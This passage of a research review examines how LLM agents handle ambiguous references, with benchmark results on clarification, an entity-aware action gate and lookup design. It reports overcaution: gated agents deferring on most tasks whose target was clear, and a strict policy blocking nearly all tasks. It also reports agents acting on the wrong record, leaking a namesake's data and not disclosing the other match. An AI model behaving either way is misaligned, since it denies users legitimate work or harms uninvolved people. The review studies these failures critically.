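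Asking for simple language made models guess more often. On the harder questions, the share of replies that answered without hedging or asking for clarification rose from 78% to 97% across models and languages. The highest average share of acceptable replies for any model was 70% without the request and 38% with it. A style instruction from a developer can therefore remove signs of doubt even if it has nothing to do with what a name refers to.

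Ellinger and Groh also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of good replies about flying things. On questions about other properties, such as sweetness or speed, its share of acceptable replies rose from 13% to 96%, mostly because it asked for clarification or hedged. But a model that asked "Which one?" every time would score 100%, so the gain doesn't show that Llama had learned when a question is worth asking.

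Another test suggests that small models can identify ambiguity they don't mention. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) tested Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on sentences in which an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere. When the models had to choose what "it" meant from a list, they almost never chose "any of the above". When asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both always answered yes. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of clear sentences, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question.

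Both models are small, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that word frequency may have affected which object the models chose. They also didn't test the same prompts on people, who may also overlook the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Neither pronoun study covers the 2026 models, and whether an agent asks before it acts is a separate question.

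### Why varied answers are a poor sign of ambiguity

If models don't volunteer that a question is ambiguous, a developer might try to detect it from outside. A common method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Each p is the share of samples that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if all samples agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. The invented counts below show how the method can fail.

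| Question | Ten sampled answers | H | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | 5 Tbilisi, 5 Atlanta | 1.00 | Yes |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | 10 Atlanta | 0 | Yes |
| Where is the Colosseum? | 5 Rome, 5 Italy | 1.00 | No |
| When was this little-known, clearly identified poet born? | 5 different years, 2 each | 2.32 | No |

The answers about the Colosseum vary because both are true, while the poet's birth year varies because the model is guessing. All ten answers are "Atlanta" because the model always interprets the name as the same entity, which is consistent with a strong bias toward the more popular one. Entropy is therefore likely to miss ambiguity when one entity is much more famous than the others with the same name.

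Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, instead call a question ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia, but the Colosseum is in both Rome and Italy. Their detector collects up to ten candidate answers and uses a separate network to estimate, for every pair, whether one answer implies, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. A small classifier then uses the resulting grid to decide whether the question is ambiguous. They trained the classifier to ignore a single invented answer, which contradicts all the others but leaves them consistent with each other.

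One test compared detectors on factual questions using F1, which combines how many ambiguous questions a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right. With Qwen2.5-14B generating the answers, the entropy detector scored 49.7 out of 100 on ambiguous questions and 2.4 on unambiguous ones. It flagged almost everything, perhaps partly because of where its cutoff lay. Asking the model directly flagged almost nothing and scored 3.7 on ambiguous questions. The new detector scored 61.3 on ambiguous questions and 85.7 on unambiguous ones. Flagging every question would score 49.7 on the ambiguous ones, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding false alarms.

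Lee and colleagues labelled this benchmark by their own definition, which favours their method. The method still led on a second dataset from other researchers, scoring 79.2 on ambiguous questions against 66.8 for entropy. They tested only Qwen2.5-14B and the older Llama 2 7B. A newer model might supply better candidate answers, but Rome and Italy would still not conflict.

Comparing answers to detect errors works particularly poorly for people. "A basketball player" and "a Berkeley professor" don't contradict each other, so a detector could accept both as descriptions of one Michael Jordan. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the network judging contradictions often needs knowledge of the entities involved. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before computing entropy, removes differences in wording but leaves other problems. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) notes that the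 method can treat "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" as separate answers. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), five identical wrong answers produce an entropy of zero.

Variation still helps predict errors if it is combined with a separate measure of ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding such a measure improved predictions for every model and dataset tested, though training the predictor required questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

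*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) generates possible interpretations of the question and measures uncertainty from those instead of from sampled answers, which also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. It reports better detection with much less computation. The approach suits a name like "Georgia", since a model can list the places with that name from memory. For "Alex", the possible interpretations are in the user's address book, and the model can't list them until it has looked there. Lee and colleagues' benchmark excludes questions that depend on the user.

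## Tests of agents that use the right tool on the wrong target

An agent that can search an address book can look up everyone called Alex before it sends an email, but it can still pick the wrong one. Babu and Indukuri gave agents simulated office records and measured how often the agents chose the correct tool but used it on the wrong person, document or event. Most of the other tests below measure whether agents notice that a request is ambiguous and ask about it.

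### Scoring the tool and the target separately

Babu and Indukuri treat an action as a tool *t*, one or more entities *e*, and other arguments such as the text of a message. If *t*\* is the correct tool and *e*\* is the entity the user meant, then

tool correct: *t* = *t*\*

entity correct: *e* = *e*\*

wrong-entity action: *t* = *t*\* but *e* ≠ *e*\*

An evaluation that checks only the tool and the format of its arguments would pass an email to the wrong Alex.

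The 60 tasks cover email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Each task comes with a small set of records that includes plausible distractors. Five models (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted every task under each of six methods, for 300 runs per method.

Four of the methods required the agent to act. In the direct method, the model read the request, the records and the tools, and wrote a tool call. A semantic filter limited the tools to those related to the request, and a causal filter limited them to those useful as the next step. Entity retrieval gave the model a list of candidate entities. The other two methods allowed the agent to ask a question or take no action.

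No method produced a wrong-tool error, so all failures of the four action-only methods involved the target. The direct and entity retrieval methods each acted on the wrong entity in 26.0% of runs, the causal filter in 25.7% and the semantic filter in 24.0%. Retrieval probably made no difference because the direct method already showed the model all the records. The filters could help little because the models already chose the right tool without them.

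### Which tasks the errors came from

The error rate depended heavily on the type of ambiguity. This table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a wrong-entity action.

| Type of task | Direct, or entity retrieval | Semantic filter | Causal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several versions of a document | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar customer accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
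| Name collision | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Same name in several systems | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Temporal (depends on a date or on which occurrence) | 100 | 90 | 97.5 |
| True ambiguity | 100 | 92 | 100 |

The percentages imply that 5 of the 60 tasks were truly ambiguous, 8 were temporal, and 13 involved a name collision or a name used in several systems. Across five models, the direct method therefore made 25 wrong-entity actions on truly ambiguous tasks, 40 on temporal tasks, and 13 on the other two types, for a total of 78, or 26.0% of the 300 runs.

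The 25 errors on truly ambiguous tasks were almost guaranteed, because the agents had to act and any action counted as wrong. Without those tasks, the error rate falls to 53 in 275, or 19%. Most of the remaining errors come from the eight temporal tasks, where models often rescheduled an internal "launch sync" meeting when the answer key listed the launch event. Five models failed all eight tasks, which could mean that the models share a weakness or that the records didn't clearly support the answer key. Only 13 errors, about 4% of all runs, came from names that several people, objects or systems shared, so the overall error rate of about a quarter is a poor guide to how often agents make this kind of mistake.

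### How the gate works

Babu and Indukuri propose a check, which they call an entity-aware action gate, between choosing a tool and running it:

1. The developer lists the types of entity that each tool needs. An email tool must have a person as its recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
2. For each mention, the system searches the records for every plausible candidate. For "Alex", it might search contacts, meeting attendees and recent email threads. It keeps doubtful candidates at this stage, because dropping one too early would hide the ambiguity.
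3. It gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits what the user seems to mean.
4. The best candidate's score must exceed a minimum, τ.
5. Its lead over the runner-up must exceed a second minimum, δ.
6. If every required mention passes both tests, the tool runs. Otherwise the agent asks a question that tells the candidates apart, for example by giving each Alex's surname and team.

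The two minimums address different problems. Suppose the minimum score τ is 0.7 and the minimum lead δ is 0.2. If Alex Chen scores 0.9 and Alex Kumar 0.4, the agent sends the email to Chen. If they score 0.9 and 0.8, it asks, because the lead is too small. If they score 0.6 and 0.1, it also asks, because the evidence for Chen is weak despite the large lead, and the right Alex may not be in the records.

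The experiment used a simpler version of this design. Babu and Indukuri implemented the gate with prompts that had the model compare candidates, and they did not train or calibrate a separate scoring system. The results therefore show how models behave when told to hold back if unsure, but not how well numerical thresholds would work. A stricter design would put the check in ordinary software that the model can't override. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does this for the decisive checks in an in-car assistant.

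Babu and Indukuri tested two versions of the gate. The first, the confidence gate, follows the steps above. The second adds the causal filter and requires the agent to write a provenance record, a note of the evidence for each entity it chose.

### What the gate costs

Both versions eliminated wrong-entity actions but completed far fewer tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. A deferral is any run in which the agent asked a question or held back from acting.

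| Outcome, out of 300 runs | Direct | Confidence gate | Gate with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 222 (74.0%) | 95 (31.7%) | 78 (26.0%) |
| Wrong-entity action | 78 (26.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Deferral on a truly ambiguous task | 0 | 25 (8.3%) | 25 (8.3%) |
| Deferral on a task with a unique answer | 0 | 180 (60.0%) | 197 (65.7%) |

The third row comes from the difference between two of the study's measures. Task success counts only correct actions, while safe success also counts deferrals on truly ambiguous tasks. The confidence gate had 31.7% task success and 40.0% safe success. The 8.3-point difference represents 25 runs, or five tasks for each of five models. All the other deferrals, 60% of all runs, were on tasks where the annotators had recorded a single correct target.

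Babu and Indukuri report an over-clarification rate of 0% and suggest that a gate need not add friction when a request is clear. But they count over-clarification only on tasks in the unambiguous category. If a request fits two documents but the records show which one the user means, a needless question about it doesn't count. The rate is 0% despite the 180 deferrals because none of them fell on an unambiguous task.

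At least 75 of the gate's 180 deferrals prevented no error. The temporal, name-collision and cross-system categories had only 105 runs in total, so the rest of the deferrals must have been on document versions, similar accounts and near-duplicate records, where the direct method never chose the wrong target. A less cautious gate could probably have completed many of these tasks safely, but the study tested only one level of caution for each version of the gate.

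Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong action. Let a completed task be worth 1, a wrong-entity action −*c* and a deferral *d*. The average value of a run is then

direct: 0.740 − 0.260*c*

confidence gate: 0.317 + 0.683*d*

The gate comes out ahead when

*c* > (0.423 − 0.683*d*) / 0.260

The gate gave up 127 correct actions to prevent 78 wrong ones. If a deferral is worth nothing, the gate is therefore worth using only when a wrong action does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a completed task does good. Deleting the wrong file or emailing a customer's data to a stranger would usually pass that threshold, and opening the wrong document usually wouldn't. This favours using the gate selectively. Babu and Indukuri already sort actions into four risk levels, from reading to deleting, which would be a natural basis for deciding when to apply it.

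A deferral often has some value. If the user answers a quick question and the agent then finishes the job, *d* might be 0.5, and the threshold drops to about 0.3. If *d* is above roughly 0.62, the gate would be the better choice even if wrong actions did no harm. If interruptions annoy the user and *d* is −0.2, the threshold rises to about 2.2. The study stopped at the agent's first decision, so it can't show which value of *d* is realistic.

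The figure of 1.6 depends on the mix of ambiguous requests. The gate would look worse in an office with many similar document versions and better in one with many confusing calendar entries. Adding more unambiguous requests wouldn't change the figure, because both methods completed all of those.

By the same calculation, the version with provenance records is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong action is worth at least about 1.8 completed tasks. It completed fewer tasks than the confidence gate, which had already eliminated every wrong-entity action. Any benefit from the records would have to come later, when someone reviews what the agent did.

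Babu and Indukuri anticipate some of these objections. They describe their figures as diagnostic failure rates under constructed conditions, not estimates of how often deployed agents fail. They also note that the comparison doesn't rule out making the action-only methods safer with a different prompt or a rule about asking. The study's main gap is that those methods never had the option of asking. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary agent that can ask at any point.

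### Search agents that may ask

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this option with search agents. For each of 210 questions, annotators paired a little-known target with a popular alternative and wrote a description that fits both. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 miles per hour while the other side tries to intercept it. The intended answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a puck and long rods, but baseball also seems to fit. GPT-4o simulated a user who had the distinguishing details. In each of up to ten rounds, the agent could search the web, ask the user a yes-or-no question or give its final answer.

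GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 17 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, but it answered only 13.7% correctly. When the prompt included the distinguishing details, GPT-5 scored 67.9%, and OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 71.5%. GPT-5 used about 31% of its rounds to ask questions, and GLM-4.5 almost never asked any.

Seven of the eight models tested with and without the search tool did better without it, and the eighth did equally well either way. GPT-5 was right 25.2% of the time when it could only ask questions and give an answer, nearly twice its score with search. Search may have taken up rounds that the agents could have spent on questions, or it may have turned up enough support for the popular answer that they stopped looking.

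Deng and colleagues also required agents to ask a minimum number of questions on a sample of 50 items. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 8% to at most 18%. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve; it had already asked questions in 74% of its rounds in the main test and was right only 7% of the time. Questions help only if they distinguish between the candidates. In one failed run, an agent asked four questions and made three searches, all about features such as pucks and ice, and answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence.

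These scores are lower than an ordinary user would see, partly because annotators revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking. The instructions also told agents not to ask the user to confirm a candidate by name, so an agent that suspected Hornussen couldn't ask, "Do you mean Hornussen?" That is the most useful question in many real cases of ambiguity, and Babu and Indukuri's gate produces questions of this type. Allowing free-form replies raised GPT-5's accuracy to 25.7%, still far below its score when given the details. InteractComp is better evidence that these models asked too few questions than of how often they would fail a real user.

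### Ambiguity in the middle of a search

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and placed the ambiguity inside longer tasks. Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 mostly Chinese questions with 463 points that call for clarification. At 38% of these, several entities fit a description. The others involve different versions of something, unclear ranking criteria or a false statement in the question.

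One question begins with a game by the studio Pathea Games that "won an award". Two of its games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the user means *Sandrock*. The later steps ask for the game it follows, that game's publisher, another of the publisher's games, and a date in that last game's history. An agent that settles on *Portia* can still find a publisher and continue, with no sign of the mistake in the next search result. If the agent asks which award, the simulated user mentions a bronze prize at an independent games competition, and a new search identifies *Sandrock*.

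When the agents were not told that questions might be ambiguous, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro answered 43.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 39.8% and Qwen3.6-Max 12.3%. The tasks contain 2.2 ambiguous points on average, but Doubao asked only 0.84 clarifying questions per task and Qwen asked 0.07. Some agents failed before reaching the later points, so this comparison slightly overstates how much they under-asked.

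Tao and colleagues also tested five models on unambiguous questions. Accuracy was 27 to 40 percentage points higher than on ambiguous ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 40.8% to 81.0%. This difference comes close to measuring how much ambiguity lowers accuracy, but DiscoBench counts false statements as a type of ambiguity, and their effect can't be separated from the rest.

A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised ten models' average detection score (F1) from 45.3 to 64.9, but their accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini gained 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 asked questions almost twice as often and lost about one point. A warning is easy to add and usually helps, but an agent can still fail at another step after it asks the right question.

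The researchers then compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached:

| Behaviour at an ambiguous point | Average success |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

Asking has a large advantage partly because of the test's design. The simulated user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity and gives it when asked a relevant question, whereas real users may not know the answer or may misunderstand. The smaller difference between the two kinds of guessing is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues suggest that agents that keep searching have often noticed several candidates but don't ask the user about them. That is plausible, but harder cases would also lead to both more searching and more errors.

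When agents asked for clarification without the hint, 79% to 95% of their questions addressed the actual ambiguity, depending on the model. The main weakness in DiscoBench was in deciding to ask, whereas in InteractComp many agents also asked unhelpful questions. The tests' rules probably explain much of this difference, since DiscoBench agents could ask open questions and the user replied with a clue.

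Models detected false statements more easily than descriptions that fit several entities. A search for something that doesn't exist returns nothing or contradictory results, while a search for an ambiguous description returns a valid result for the wrong entity. An agent is more likely to notice a namesake if the lookup lists both records, as the lookup did for the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' customer-service test.

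### Asking only when the records can't settle it

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) penalises both guessing and needless questions. If it only rewarded questions, an agent that asked about everything would score well but be tiresome to use. The benchmark tests an in-car assistant that has 58 tools, must follow 19 rules and talks to a simulated driver. In one of its 50 disambiguation tasks, the driver wants to go to Paris and there are several routes. The agent's instructions tell it to check its own sources before asking, so if the driver's stored preferences include always taking the fastest route, it should find that preference and choose that route. Otherwise it should ask.

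Under this rule, the 180 deferrals on resolvable tasks in Babu and Indukuri's study would probably also count as failures, if the records did identify the target.

Kirmayr and colleagues ran every task three times. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of the disambiguation tasks but all three times on only 36%, so on about a third of them it succeeded in some trials and failed in others. No model succeeded all three times on more than half of the tasks. The main cause was that agents acted before they had gathered the information they needed. One successful trial of an ambiguous request is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle it correctly next time.

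Some of these tasks concern routes or car settings, so the result is about incomplete requests in general and only partly about mistaken identity. The scores also predate the newest models. The benchmark is still in use, and *Policy as Code* (2026) reports that the public version now has 254 tasks, up from 240 across all task types, and that a task still passes only when all three runs succeed.

### When a description is clear enough

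A wrong final answer doesn't prove that an agent chose the wrong entity. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions that describe an unnamed entity, such as a mountain, and ask for a number calculated from its properties. Each description is supposed to fit only one entity, so the test measures how well models identify it rather than whether they ask for clarification. Models had to give both the entity and the number, apparently from memory, since the prompt mentioned no tools.

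Claude Opus 4.6 named the right entity 86% of the time but calculated the right number only 20% of the time. In 64% of its failures, it had the right entity but the wrong figure for a property, such as a mountain's height. Misidentification accounted for 14%. Scoring only the final number would have made the model look much worse at identifying entities than it was. This supports Babu and Indukuri's decision to record the target separately, although their tasks involve actions and these involve calculations.

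Experts who checked the 354 questions found faults in 86, including 24 with a description that was ambiguous or fit more than one entity, even though the generating software had already discarded questions it judged ambiguous. Two experts independently reviewed 159 questions and agreed on 76% of them. Ambiguity contributed to 15 of the 38 disagreements. If trained annotators often disagree about whether a description singles out one entity, then whether an agent's clarifying question is sensible or needless is partly a matter of judgement. In a study with five truly ambiguous tasks, reclassifying one task would noticeably change the results.

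### People often act first

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, checked whether people always ask when a reference is unclear, using 100 conversations from a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see a target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks.

Builders and architects asked many questions, including 182 requests for clarification, but these were mostly about the task, such as the colour or direction of the blocks, and almost never about an ambiguous reference. The researchers examined 16 phrases that could refer to more than one object or place, such as "the red end", and the human builders asked about none of them. Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five, DeepSeek-R1 8B about three and the older Llama 2 13B about none. Prompting Llama 2 with a worked example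 of step-by-step reasoning raised its count to three.

The models' prompt required them to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, but the human players were never told to do this. One person judged which questions were relevant, and all the models were small or old by late-2026 standards. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but the human players' behaviour is clear enough.

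The builders usually guessed, placed the blocks and then asked something like "like that?" In one conversation, a builder misunderstood "the previous one", the architect replied that it was "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed it. This works well in the game because the architect sees every move and a misplaced block takes seconds to remove. An agent could reasonably do the same with a draft email that the user will read before sending, but asking after the email has gone to the wrong Alex is too late.

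## Experiments that vary what a lookup shows the agent

An agent has little reason to ask which Alex the user means unless something it reads suggests that there are several. An address-book search might list every Alex, return one with the total number of matches, or return only one. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of these differences by keeping the user's request fixed and changing what the search returned.

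In one of the 16 tasks, a user asks a travel assistant to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent can search reservations by passenger name, open one by its ID and permanently cancel one. Its system prompt states only its role. The database holds either one or two reservations under that name. When there are two, the request doesn't indicate which one to cancel, so the agent should end with a question, and any cancellation is a mistake. Each agent attempted each task five times per condition, which gives 80 runs per agent in each condition.

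### A rule for when an agent may act

The request takes for granted that exactly one reservation fits the name. Linguists call an unstated assumption of this kind a presupposition, and Zhao and colleagues base their rule for acting on it. Every claim that an action depends on, whether the user stated it or took it for granted, must meet one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

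- What the agent has read shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returned one reservation.
- The agent asked the user about the claim, and the user settled it or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent told the user about the doubt while the user could still undo the action.

They also state the first condition formally. Let σ be the set of database states that could have produced everything the agent has read, and φ the set of states in which the claim is true. The evidence settles the claim if σ ⊆ φ, refutes it if σ and φ share no states, and otherwise leaves it open. If a search result includes a total of two matches, every state in σ has two matching reservations, which refutes the claim that only one matches. If a search returns only the first match, σ includes states with one matching reservation and states with two, so the claim stays open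 even if only one reservation matches.

An agent with a first-match search must therefore ask every time before an irreversible action, however unlikely a namesake is. This rule is stricter than weighing the inconvenience of questions against the harm of errors. A company whose customers rarely share names would question almost all of them unnecessarily, which is a good reason to change the search instead of the agent.

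### Why no agent can tell the two cases apart

Suppose database A has one Sophia Silva and database B has two, but every lookup available to the agent returns the same results with the same probabilities in both. The agent starts from the same request and instructions, so it is equally likely to search, ask or cancel first in A and in B. If it searches, each possible result is equally likely in A and B, so the probabilities for its next move are also the same, and this holds for every further lookup. The agent must therefore be equally likely to cancel without asking in both databases, so if it does this 98% of the time when there is one reservation, it will also do it 98% of the time when there are two.

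This holds for any agent, however capable, even if a developer adds a cautionary prompt, a second model that reviews the transcript, or a gate on the agent's own call, as long as the addition has only the same information. Such a check can make the agent act less often, but by the same amount in both databases.

Slightly different lookups can lead to slightly different acting rates. If the probability of any set of possible transcripts differs by at most ε between the two databases, the acting rates also differ by at most ε. This argument applies only until the agent asks the user its first question, because the user's answer can add information that no lookup contains.

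### What 36 earlier agents and three newer ones did

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, separately, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent acted.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
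| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| The first of two, with a total of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier agents acted almost as often with a hidden second record as with a single record, as expected from the argument. With any of the three first-match searches, no earlier agent's rate changed by more than 12.5 points between one record and two. Individual rates varied a little because IDs and other details differed between the databases and each rate came from only 80 runs. When the search gave no sign of a second record, the agents weren't really at fault for acting. That search had the same description as the one that listed every match, so an agent that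 trusted the description would conclude that there was only one reservation.

When the search listed one record but reported a total of two, the agents had enough information to see that the name was ambiguous, yet 23 of the 36 still acted in more than half of their runs. Only six did so when the search listed both records. The averages include agents that often asked for clarification even when a request was clear, such as Mistral Large 3, which acted on only 8% of clear requests. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted when one record matched, 65% of runs ended in an action when the search showed the second record only in the total, compared with 24% when it listed both records.

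The newest models never acted when the lookup counted or listed a second record. The note also made them cautious, but it lowered their acting rates to between 4% and 13% even when there was only one reservation. The note appeared every time, so it couldn't show whether a second record existed. A count avoids this problem because it changes when there is a second record.

### Knowing about a record and opening it

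Most of the earlier agents could report the correct total when asked for it separately. Some also mentioned the total in their reasoning but acted anyway. MiniMax M2.5 did this in 27 of the 30 runs the researchers could check.

Whether an agent opened the second record was a much better predictor of whether it then acted. In the 2,880 runs with a count, the earlier agents opened the second record 855 times and then acted in 8% of those runs, compared with 74% of the rest. The newest models opened it every time. When Zhao and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on the same task, the rate of acting was still 48 percentage points lower after the agent had opened the record, so the whole gap can't be explained by cautious agents both looking more and acting less.

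The earlier agents sometimes acted even when the lookup listed both records. When a request first named a different, unambiguous reservation to cancel, 29 of the 36 agents then acted on the ambiguous one in at least a third of runs. When the task was to send the reservation's details to an outside email address, five agents acted in at least 90% of runs.

### Cautionary prompts, more reasoning and an undo option

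Another prompt told agents to report what they had found and ask, rather than choose, when a description fits several records. With this prompt, the share of agents' runs that ended in action when the search counted a second record fell from 54% to 9%. Much of this drop was general caution, as sixteen of the 36 agents acted on at most a quarter of clear requests. Only seven still acted on at least 80% of clear requests while acting far less often when the search counted a second record.

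When the search hid the second record, the prompt reduced the rate of acting on a single record by more than 20 points for 23 agents. But each agent's rates of acting with one record and with two differed by at most 9 points, so the prompt again reduced both rates by about the same amount.

More reasoning helped when the search gave the agent something to follow up. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, opened the counted record in 8%, 79% and 95% of runs. When there were two records, it acted in 95%, 14% and 3% of runs; when there was one, it acted in close to 100% at every level. Extra reasoning barely helped in the retail test described below, where the lookup did not show the second customer. There, the same model changed the wrong account in 20, 19 and 17 of 87 conversations at the three levels.

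Thirteen agents also repeated some tasks with a reversible action and a tool for restoring the record. Some agents that had held back before acted more often. The rule permits acting if the agent tells the user about the other match in time, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted on a counted record failed to tell the user in at least half of those cases. A developer who relies on an undo option should therefore probably have ordinary software show the user the other match.

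### When the user says there is only one

Users sometimes add a claim that the records contradict. A second set of 16 tasks tested 31 of the earlier agents on such requests. For example, a user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but its record showed one file. Among the 27 agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, 28% of runs ended in an action when the search result gave a file count, and 29% did when it listed the file. Without the user's claim, the agents acted in 67% and 69% of runs. The claim seems to have prompted agents to check it against the record, and a count was enough for that check.

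The user's claim that there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva had the opposite effect. With it, the 18 reliable agents acted on a counted second record in 78% of runs, up from 65%. GLM-4.7 changed the most. With the claim, it opened the second record in 5% of runs, down from 79%, and acted in 95%, up from 9%. The newest models opened both records every time and never acted.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record they will change, but accept claims about other records without checking unless they can see those records. This fits the averages, although the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and subject. Someone who doesn't know they have a namesake could sincerely make the false claim about Sophia Silva, so agents shouldn't treat the claim as strong evidence.

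### Adding a namesake to a shop's database

The retail test used the shop tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model plays a customer who wants to return, exchange or cancel something. Yao and colleagues refined each task until they were certain it had only one correct outcome, and they score the agent by comparing the final database with that outcome. The shop's policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, and to get explicit confirmation before it changes anything.

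The name-and-zip lookup returns the first match. This flaw has no effect in the original benchmark because no two of its 500 customers share both a name and a zip code. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the user's name and zip code to 87 tasks. The two customers had different streets, email addresses, payment methods and orders, so an attentive agent could have noticed that the second customer's account lacked the orders the user asked about.

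Thirteen earlier agents held 1,131 conversations in which the namesake came first in the database. They changed the namesake's account in 23% of these conversations, usually without questioning whether it was the right one. The rate was 26% in a second version, where the simulated customer could give a street address if asked. The agents completed 10–12% of the tasks, compared with about 65% when there was no namesake. They also revealed some of the namesake's data, such as an email address or order number, in over 90% of conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong account in 18 of their 80 conversations, even though they had opened all the second records counted in the reservation test.

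### Comparing four lookups

The researchers then compared four versions of the lookup. In each test, the customer knew their street address. The original version returns the first match, and its log shows only that match. The complete version returns every match. The masked version also returns every match, but hides part of each street address, as in "7** Park Avenue". The street check returns no account until the agent supplies a street address that matches one of the accounts.

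The table gives percentages of conversations for the 13 earlier agents. For the first three lookups, it averages runs with the namesake first and runs with the requester first. The original lookup caused no wrong-account changes when the requester came first, so its average is half the 26% above.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Leaked the namesake's data | Named the namesake's street | Completed the task |
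|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Complete | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |
| No namesake in the database | – | – | – | 66.0 |

The complete lookup prevented most wrong-account changes, but agents often read both profiles to tell the customers apart and then repeated the namesake's details to the user. Masking nearly eliminated wrong-account changes and greatly reduced these leaks. But even with masking, agents usually revealed the namesake's street name by asking the user to choose between the two partly hidden addresses.

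With the street check, the agent first searches by name and zip code. If two customers match, the lookup lists neither account and returns an error that a street address is required. The agent asks the user for the address and searches again, and the lookup returns only the account with that street. If no street matches, the agent gets another error and still sees no accounts.

This works because the error appears only when there are several matches, so the agent can distinguish two cases that looked identical in the original lookup. The user then supplies a fact that singles out one account. With a truthful user, the agent never receives the namesake's record, so the zeros in the table follow from the design. The experiment measured whether agents could still complete their tasks. They completed about as many as they did without a namesake, and no earlier agent's completion rate fell by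 more than 6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 64 of 80 tasks, compared with 67 without a namesake.

The street check works only if the user is truthful and knows the address on file, and the two customers have different street addresses. It would not separate a parent and child with the same name in the same house. A neighbour might know the address, so Zhao and colleagues say that a deployed version would also need authentication. They did not test the complete lookup with an instruction to ask for the street, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from asking a useful question and how much from withholding the accounts.

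Asking didn't always prevent the error. In the runs with the original customer, who could give a street address only if the task supplied one, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these changes followed a reply with too little information to distinguish the customers, and none followed a reply that identified the account.

A stricter written policy worked badly. The researchers added a note that other customers might match, and a rule that a name and zip code do not identify a customer when others might match. The two newest models then made no wrong-account changes, but even when there was no namesake, they completed only 2 of 80 tasks because they needed an email address that the simulated customer did not have.

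Real customers would usually have one, so this failure is partly a product of the simulation. The simulated customer also invented email addresses when asked, or picked one the agent had listed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users behaved differently from people on the same benchmark. So the completion rates may not carry over to a real shop, even if the street check itself would.

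### How often deployed tools hide other matches

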